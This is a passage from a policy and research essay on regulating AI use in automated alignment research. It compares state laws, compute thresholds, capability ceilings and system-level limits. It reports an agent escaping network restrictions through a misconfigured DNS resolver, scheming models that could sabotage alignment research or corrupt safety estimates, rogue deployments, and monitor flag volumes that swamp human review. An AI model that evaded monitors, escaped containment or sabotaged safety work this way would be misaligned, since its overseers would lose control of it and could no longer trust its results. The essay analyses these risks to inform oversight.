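- carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

This is a system-level definition because the risk comes from what a developer does with the model. "Storage" covers poorly guarded weights, and "use" covers research agents used only inside the laboratory. The law excludes help that people could get from public sources, so it counts only the marginal risk from the model.

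SB 53 treats internal use differently from release. The law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so running 100,000 agents in-house does not trigger the public report required when a developer deploys a new model. But a large developer's safety framework must cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and the developer must review its precautions before using a model "extensively internally". It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of these risks, normally every three months.

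The incident-reporting requirement is narrower. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", which includes a loss of control only if it kills or injures somebody. An incident that hurts nobody can still count if a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An escape like the one in September, when an OpenAI agent found a gap in the network restrictions, would probably not qualify unless the agent had also deceived the company.

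SB 53 does not forbid setting (c). It requires large developers to set, publish and comply with their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. California law therefore adopts whatever definition of danger each company writes, including Anthropic's thresholds based on usage and OpenAI's based on capability.

Illinois has enacted a similar law, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. Its definitions and thresholds closely track those in California's and New York's laws (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Its main addition is a requirement that large developers pay an independent auditor to check their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the audits start a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate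 Frontier AI*). These audits check whether a company has kept its promises, but may reveal little about whether the promises were adequate.

### What training compute misses

All these laws use training compute to decide which models matter. Two models that OpenAI released in September 2024 showed the weakness of this approach: o1, which was trained to reason at length before answering, and o1-mini, a much smaller version. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that o1-mini could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Yet it would almost certainly have escaped SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill with a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which Newsom vetoed that month.

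Much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, which at the time used far less computing power than the rest of training. A threshold for training compute also doesn't count the computing power used to run more copies of a model or to let it reason for longer, which improved o1's answers. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that hundreds of small models working in parallel are less dangerous than one large model just because each took less computing power to train.

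Counting the operations used to train a model is difficult. Developers use existing models to generate training data, and a regulator could include or exclude the computing power for that. Training runs also fail and restart from an earlier point, so some of the work is repeated. Automated research makes the problem harder. A developer could use a model above the threshold to find a more efficient design, then use that design to train an equally capable successor below the threshold. The law would have to cover the successor because of its origin or leave it unregulated.

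A fixed threshold can also cover too much. The experts who chaired drafting of the European code expected its safety chapter to apply to 5 to 15 providers. In their statement on the final version, they warned that hundreds of models could pass 10<sup>25</sup> operations within a few years. The Commission can change the European threshold. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend any updates by January 1, 2027, and every year after that.

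Instead of using training compute, a law could apply to any model with dangerous capabilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that developers would then have a reason not to look for those capabilities. The public currently depends on developers for most of what it knows about the risks. Developers also know roughly how much compute they will use before they start training. Compute is a rough measure, but that matters less in SB 53, which uses it to determine who has to publish and report, than it would in a law restricting which models a company may run.

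### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating large developers. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They compare AI companies to banks, where a failure in the firm's processes can suddenly make a safe product risky. By contrast, a drug manufacturer rarely does anything that makes a drug more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

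They give examples of risks that rules about models would miss. A developer might guard a new training technique so badly that a foreign government steals it, or hire someone who sabotages its security. It might also own two models that are dangerous only in combination, such as a skilled agent with no secret knowledge of pathogens and a much weaker model that has it. Rules about uses have a different weakness. If a model became deceptive during training, its users could hardly detect this, and they might be its first victims.

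Regulating the company also avoids having to define a "new" model. Developers constantly fine-tune models, combine them and connect them to different software, so a law that requires them to report each new model must specify how large a change counts. A large developer could instead report regularly on any dangerous abilities it has found in the models and systems it is training, storing or using, and separately on any decision likely to add much risk. For automated alignment research, this could include a decision to go from a hundred agents to 100,000, even if they all run on an existing model.

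One objection is that a company could split its spending among several legal entities. This is probably manageable, because banking and labour law already have tests for companies under common control, and SB 53 counts the revenue of affiliates.

Capable models from small companies are a more serious problem. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $110 million in two years, even if chips got no cheaper. A company far below the spending threshold could then build a model as dangerous as today's frontier models. It might even be able to start from published weights instead of training from scratch. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no very good answer for how to regulate such models. They argue that the largest developers will still create distinctive risks, and that society should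 invest heavily in making critical infrastructure more resilient. California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may one day need further legislation.

For loss of control, the gap may matter less at first, because a small company is unlikely to have the chips for 100,000 agents.

A regulator also can't use a spending threshold to judge whether a particular deployment is too dangerous, because the same company could run settings (a), (b) and (c) in the same week with the same research budget. Regulating companies determines who must answer to the regulator, but the regulator still needs a model-level or system-level definition to judge their answers. Ball and Ramakrishnan largely accept this, since they leave the requirements open and expect many to concern models and systems.

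They also suggest, as an intermediate step, a law that uses a model threshold to decide which companies it covers, then regulates those companies' activities. SB 53 resembles this less than it first appears to, because the frameworks and risk assessments it requires cover only frontier models. If a large developer ran 100,000 copies of a model like o1-mini, the law's duties on internal use would not apply to those copies. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal to Congress also combined model and company triggers. Quartz (2026) reported that it would cover models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending.

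### Amodei's proposals

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed stronger rules on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). His proposed federal law has five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier. He opposes stopping or pausing AI development altogether.

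The embedded evaluators would examine a company's practices, as an entity-based law might require. Another proposal applies to models and would let the government block releases, and also "internal frontier training/deployments", if they posed an unacceptable risk to the public. Unlike any of the export controls or state laws, this power would cover setting (c) before anything left the laboratory. Officials would have to decide which risks are unacceptable. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports the power but expects these judgements to be contested, given the state of the science of risk assessment.

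The speed limit would restrict how a company uses a model. For perhaps 60 to 90 days after developing a model with significantly greater capabilities, the company could not use it to make future frontier models more capable. The current wording would still allow the company to use the model for alignment research during that time. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, which also bars only research aimed at improving the capabilities of later models.

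A rule like this could give alignment researchers a head start with each new model, but like other rules based on purpose, it is hard to apply when the same work can serve more than one purpose. A better method of training models to be honest may also make them more useful, and an agent that studies how training shapes motives needs much the same access as one that studies how to make training faster. A laboratory could therefore describe much of its work as either alignment or capabilities research. The wait also offers little protection if the model is already scheming, since it could sabotage the alignment research it was allowed to do.

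Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, modelled the effects and found that the longer wait would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months if it began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement in models. Keeping up Anthropic's 14-day wait throughout would delay it by about two weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic has also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. In Lifland's modelling, that postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. These figures are very uncertain, but they suggest that restricting what a model may be used for can slow a laboratory more than postponing the next model, because research continues during the postponement.

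*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) calls the 14-day offer inadequate. Lifland wants a longer wait and would prefer limits on the computing power that companies use for AI research.

Others think the proposals go too far. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called them "regulatory capture", meaning rules that benefit the companies they are supposed to restrain. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, especially if they sell a single family of models, but the makers of many small custom models cannot.

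This is a good argument against applying the duties to every model, but a much weaker one against a law with a high spending or revenue threshold, like the one Anthropic proposed in June, because such a law would exempt most start-ups. Passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) show that Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules and does not want compliance to shield companies from liability. A company that mainly wanted protection would be more likely to ask for the opposite. But exempting small developers to answer Sacks widens the gap that Ball and Ramakrishnan could not close, and VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about small models that anyone can download and modify. As of early December, Congress had passed none of these proposals.

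| Rule | Trigger | What it regulates | Internal research use |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules on systemic risk | 10<sup>25</sup> operations, tested capabilities or designation | Models | Unclear before a model is on the market; the voluntary code covers it |
| EU high-risk rules | Intended purpose | Systems | AI research is not a listed purpose |
| SB 53 | 10<sup>26</sup> operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Developers of frontier models | Allowed; large developers assess the risk and report to the state |
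| SB 315, from 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Much the same, with yearly audits from 2028 |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal | For example, $1 billion a year in AI research spending | Companies | Covered, with the requirements left open |
| Amodei's blocking power | Unacceptable risk to the public | Frontier models, including in training | The government could stop it |
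| Amodei's waiting period | Significantly greater capabilities | One use of a model | No capabilities research for 60 to 90 days; alignment research apparently allowed |

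## Where each definition puts the boundary for alignment research

A regulator with the power to block a laboratory's internal use of its models would still need a rule for when to use that power. So would a laboratory that wanted to stop in time. Most proposals come down to one of four rules:

- Capability ceiling: nobody may run a model whose capabilities exceed a threshold.
- System limit: a developer may run a model in any deployment where the risk of catastrophe stays below a limit.
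- Worst plausible deployment: a developer may run a model only if the risk would stay below the limit wherever the model might realistically end up.
- Combined rule: nobody may run a model above a ceiling, and each model below it has a list of permitted deployments.

The table applies the definitions to the hypothetical model in three settings: (a) one instance answers questions, (b) 100 agents run in a closed cluster, and (c) 100,000 agents have internet access and can change training code. The invented risks are the same as before: 0.01% in (b), 0.8% in (c) and 10% if the weights become public. The risk limit is 0.1%.

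| Rule | Settings allowed | Alignment work lost | What to measure, and who could do it | What forces a new decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability ceiling | All three or none | None below the ceiling, all of it above | The most the model could do with good tools; the developer, and outside testers with full access to the model | A new model, further training, or a better way of drawing out abilities |
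| System limit | (a) and (b) | Work that needs the internet, the company's own training code or huge numbers of agents | Access, number of agents and quality of monitoring; the developer, and evaluators inside the company | Any change in the model, its access or its safeguards |
| Worst plausible deployment | None | All of it | Security of the weights, and pressure on the company to change its plans; security experts and outside auditors | A theft, better security or a new company policy |
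| Combined rule | (a) and (b), if the model is below the ceiling | The same as under the system limit; all of it above the ceiling | Both the model and the deployment; the developer and outside evaluators | A new model, or a deployment that is not on the list |

Under a capability ceiling, a laboratory can expand its use of a model just below the threshold from one chat window to 100,000 agents without approval, but it can't use a model just above the threshold even to comment on a proof.

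Staying in (a) limits a laboratory's use of AI for empirical alignment research more than for conceptual research. Carlsmith says that empirical research resembles ordinary science, while people have to judge conceptual research mostly by thinking about it. An instance in (a) can do conceptual research, which needs little more than text, but running experiments takes something like (b). Carlsmith is more optimistic about automating empirical research, because people can check it more easily, and hopes it will then help to automate conceptual research. A rule that allowed only (a) would therefore limit AI to conceptual research, which is harder to check.

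The system limit also allows (b), which covers most of what Chen and colleagues' agents did on their ten alignment failures. But someone has to measure whether the safeguards work at the planned scale. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., Apollo Research, 2026) compiles figures that show how much scale matters. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time. That number is much closer to (c) than to (b), though the agents' access may not be. Automated monitors on the company's most-used internal platform flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people reviewed about 50.

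As a rough guide, suppose these agents produced these flags and the number of flags rises in proportion to the number of agents. A hundred agents would then produce about 330 flags a week, of which the same reviewers could read 15%, while 100,000 agents would produce about 330,000, of which they could read 0.015%. A safety case that relied on people reading the flags might be reasonable for (b) but worthless for (c).

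Judging by the worst plausible deployment rules out even (a), because thieves can steal the weights whatever the developer was using them for. Restricting the agents further doesn't help, so the developer has to either improve security until theft and leaks are no longer plausible or delete the model.

OpenAI adopted something close to the combined rule in August 2026, though without an absolute ceiling. Its rules were stricter for more capable models, and whether they applied to a piece of work depended on the model's access. OpenAI required its new monitoring for training and evaluations that used tools if the model was at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it required the monitoring whenever the model ran with tools.

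### Where the two definitions agree

A natural place for the combined rule's ceiling is the point where the model-level and system-level definitions agree that a model is too dangerous. They agree when no realistic restriction changes what the model could bring about. If *R*(*m*, *d*) is the chance that model *m* causes a catastrophe in deployment *d*, and *L* is the limit, it is enough that

*R*(*m*, *d*) > *L* for every realistic *d* in which the model is still of some use.

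Restrictions may still lower the risk, but they can't bring it below the limit. A model might meet this condition because it can talk or hack its way out of any set-up, so it can reach much the same capabilities wherever it starts. A dangerous model without that skill could also meet it if its developer has published the weights and nobody can restrict it.

The definitions also agree about a model that would be safe in every realistic deployment, including (c). They disagree about models that would be safe in some realistic deployments but not in others, such as the hypothetical model, which is safe enough in (b) but not in (c). If a window exists under only one definition, it contains only models like this.

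Better containment raises the ceiling, so even this ceiling depends on more than the weights. It also needs a margin, because a safeguard may be weaker than it looks. A cautious developer could require that the model stay safe if any one safeguard failed. In August, OpenAI said it had designed its network controls so that a single compromised workload or service would not open a way to the internet. According to ifeng.com's November 2026 report, an agent got limited access in September through a misconfigured DNS resolver, part of the system that looks up internet addresses.

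### Typical errors

A capability ceiling can rule out work that would be safe and useful. If the ceiling were set at OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks, OpenAI could not have used Astra for any alignment research, even to read transcripts in a sealed environment.

A model-level definition can also miss danger that comes from scale and access. Pistillo and colleagues point out that companies' model reports cover individual models at public release, not how the company organises its research. Between February and August 2026, the share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude led, with people supervising and approving the results, rose from under 1% to 26%. Someone who read only the report on each new model could easily have missed this increase.

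*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) goes further and argues that AI safety as now practised "makes the model secure, not the system safe". This criticism is too harsh on the leading companies, whose loss-of-control thresholds already refer to oversight and access, but it is fair when applied to a ceiling based on capability alone.

The most common error with a system limit is to raise it gradually. Suppose a laboratory starts with the 100 agents of (b) and doubles the number whenever the last increase caused no trouble. After ten doublings it has 102,400 agents, more than in (c), though each step only doubled a number that had seemed safe. The laboratory can avoid this by comparing each proposed increase with the last deployment that someone assessed from scratch. It could also decide in advance which increases need a full review. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to disclose which decisions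 they will always reserve for people, and the decision to exceed 1,000 agents could be one of them.

A system-level judgement can also fail suddenly, because it depends on assumptions about the setting. If the closed cluster turns out to be open, (b) may become something like (c), even though the weights are the same and nobody decided on the change. In the invented example, the risk would then jump from 0.01% towards 0.8%. An incident may also overwhelm the safeguards at the same time. If it set off 5,000 flags and people kept reviewing 50 a week, the reviews would take almost two years, though a company would presumably find more reviewers in an emergency.

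*AI Safety* (2026) classifies incidents by the main source of the failure, without excluding other sources. Model-level failures lie in how a model interprets and pursues its goal, and system-level failures lie in the surrounding software, permissions and oversight. The distinction affects how much a developer has to reconsider after an incident. A misconfigured server is a reason to check everything on the same network, whereas a model's readiness to attack strangers is a reason to reconsider every deployment that uses those weights, including deployments with no faults of their own.

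### The argument that there is no window

All of this assumes that some AI can help substantially with alignment research before it could take over. People who hold what Carlsmith calls the "no sweet spot view" reject this assumption. They argue that an AI able to solve alignment would have to outperform the best human experts in AI research, safety and much else, and that those skills might be enough for it to take over if it ran fast and in large numbers.

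The sceptics also doubt that such an AI would remain unaware of its own motives. Its instructions will contain conflicts and ambiguities, so it has to be good at working out what competing aims imply. It would also spend the equivalent of years studying what drives AIs. If its aims differed from its developers', it would very probably notice, and would then have a reason not to help. Even if some level of ability avoids both problems, they think the range is too narrow for current methods to hit and competing companies would not stop there.

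This argument mostly assumes a model-level definition, since it goes from an AI's skills to what the AI could bring about, with little about what the AI is connected to. The step about speed and numbers is an exception because both depend partly on the deployment. For example, a laboratory with an AI capable of alignment research doesn't have to run 100,000 copies of it.

One reply uses the system-level definition. Its supporters hope to get useful work out of an AI that knows it is misaligned, by monitoring it and limiting its options. They claim only that an AI too weak to rebel could do a lot of the safety research, not all of it. If people deferred to an AI on everything to do with safety, it would be able to take over almost by definition.

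Another reply is that the AI might not be scheming. Its developers would only need it to pursue the aims they intended when they rely on it for safety research, not to have a complete set of human values. That may be much easier to achieve with an AI only slightly better than human experts than with a superintelligence. The sceptics respond that nobody knows how to build specific goals into weak AIs either. This part of the dispute is about the AI's motives, so no capability threshold or limit on access can settle it.

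### Whether restricting access answers it

Restricting access works well for partial automation. A model in (b) may know how to attack a hospital but have no connection to one, while people check its experiments on small models. But restricting access becomes less effective as the model gets better at escaping. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI's experience with Hugging Face showed that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models.

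Restrictions reduce the danger much less when alignment research is fully automated, because an AI can do harm through the research itself. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* describes a programme in which many instances of one AI, along with human researchers, study how to align the next and finally estimate the probability that it is not scheming. If that probability is high enough, the developer deploys the new AI, which then helps to assess the one after it. An AI with no internet access could still corrupt the estimate, and people who no longer understood the research would have little chance of noticing.

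*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) argues that fully automating alignment research "seems a contradiction in terms", since building the final automated researcher would itself be the last alignment work that people do. Much of the work could still be automated without reaching that point. Carlsmith distinguishes an AI that does alignment research at top human level from a "hand-off", after which people play no meaningful part in keeping the research safe or good. In principle, the AI could do all the research while people evaluate the results and step in only when they find a problem.

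The main question is how much of the necessary research an AI can do while people can still check it. If alignment mostly takes many ordinary experiments, AIs that are far from able to take over could do much of it in (b). If it takes a few conceptual breakthroughs beyond the best human researchers, an AI that could make them would probably be much harder to contain, and the window might be tiny or not exist.

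Evidence from 2026 supports the existence of a window for the easier kind of work. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether agents used internally at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust. Later that year, automated researchers beat human experts' ideas on well-defined alignment failures. The two findings concern different models, though, and METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. The sceptics can also accept both findings, because mitigating ten known failures is far from solving alignment.

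Carlsmith expects that any AI able to cause a loss of control could also do top-level alignment research. He points out that a rogue AI would eventually have to solve the alignment problem for itself. This doesn't refute the sceptics either, because they make the converse claim, that an AI able to solve alignment could also take over. If both are right, any AI with one ability would also have the other.

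In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, from January 2025, Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak predicted that there would be no clear gap in time between an AI that can do expert AI research by itself and the wide use of powerful agents, because AI's abilities are uneven and many companies and countries are developing and deploying it at once. He expects that by the time a superhuman safety researcher exists, AI will be deeply embedded in society, including in uses with huge potential for harm.

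Barak's argument assumes a system-level view in which the system is wide enough to include everyone else's AIs, so confining one laboratory's agents to (b) does not answer it. His prediction looks right so far, as companies already sell capable agents while automated alignment research is still mostly limited to narrow problems. However, widely used agents don't close the window in Carlsmith's sense unless they could take over.

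Barak still wants to use AI for safety research. He recommends spending a fixed and sufficiently high share of computing power on safety at all times, rather than using AI for safety first and for everything else later. This is a sensible hedge if a developer can't tell whether a window exists or when it will close. Amodei's proposed waiting period would instead set aside time after each major advance, which works only if the new model isn't already too dangerous to use.

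### Beyond the sweet spot

The research can continue after the window closes. Carlsmith calls the next stage the "AI for AI safety spicy zone", in which AIs could disempower humanity and people rely on the AIs choosing not to. He considers it much scarier than the sweet spot, but thinks developers could still use AI for safety there if they had made enough progress on shaping the AIs' motives. Developers will eventually have to enter this zone unless they can contain even superintelligent agents without relying on the agents' motives, or decide never to build such agents.

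Vulnerability in this zone varies partly with how many ways AIs have to take over and how easy each one is. Carlsmith argues that both affect whether an AI would be motivated to try. If there are more ways, an AI's inhibitions are less likely to rule out all of them. For example, an AI that would never harm a person might still be willing to copy itself to a server that nobody monitors. And if success is more likely, an AI needs less ambition for an attempt to be worthwhile. Carlsmith thinks that arguments about AI risk focus too often on the extreme case, where AIs could take over very easily in many different ways.

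This makes the upper edge of the window less abrupt than the word "ceiling" suggests. If a developer went past the ceiling, perhaps because a rival already had, neither (b) nor (c) would be safe by the original standard. The developer would still be much better off running its model in (b), because restrictions that no longer rule out a takeover can still make one harder.

Stix and colleagues argue that even if researchers solved alignment, an AI with this much power could cause a loss of control through an ordinary malfunction. They would therefore keep control measures, monitoring and emergency plans in place indefinitely.

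### What a company could do and what it would do

Carlsmith calls the most powerful AI that a developer can deploy safely the developer's "safety range". The alignment researcher John Wentworth commented that this range may be very different in theory and in practice, and he distinguished three levels. The highest assumes that a company does everything right by current understanding, which Wentworth thinks no company of more than about ten people has ever managed in a new field. The second, lower level accounts for how well the company's staff actually coordinate. The third, which may be lower still, is the most powerful AI that the company would actually aim for and survive. Wentworth added that every developer has its own range and that humanity's survival depends on all of them.

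Carlsmith, who preferred a simple model, replied that he had already named many of these complications. For example, he noted in a footnote to his earlier essay that a developer able to build an AI safely may still choose an unsafe method. But anyone who writes a system limit has to pick one of Wentworth's levels, and the choice can make a large difference.

For example, in August 2026 OpenAI expected its teams to pause an activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was a false alarm. During the September breach, a person began reviewing the alert within about three minutes, but the agent's run continued for another two and a half hours. A limit based on the 30-minute plan would have allowed for a fifth of the time the agent actually had.

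A better limit would be based on measured performance. Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, among the agents' work and counting how many get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. American airports already test their staff by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto X-ray screens. Apollo Research has run such tests on some of Anthropic's and OpenAI's automated monitors, but nobody has published one on the people who review what the monitors flag.

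Outsiders would have to run or check such tests, since a company has little reason to publicise a bad result. METR's assessment of the four developers is the closest precedent, because it covered how companies used and monitored their agents as well as what the models could do. But any of the four could have withdrawn without METR telling the public. A company whose practice fell far short of its plans would have had the most reason to withdraw, and a limit based on the plan would be most misleading for that company's agents.
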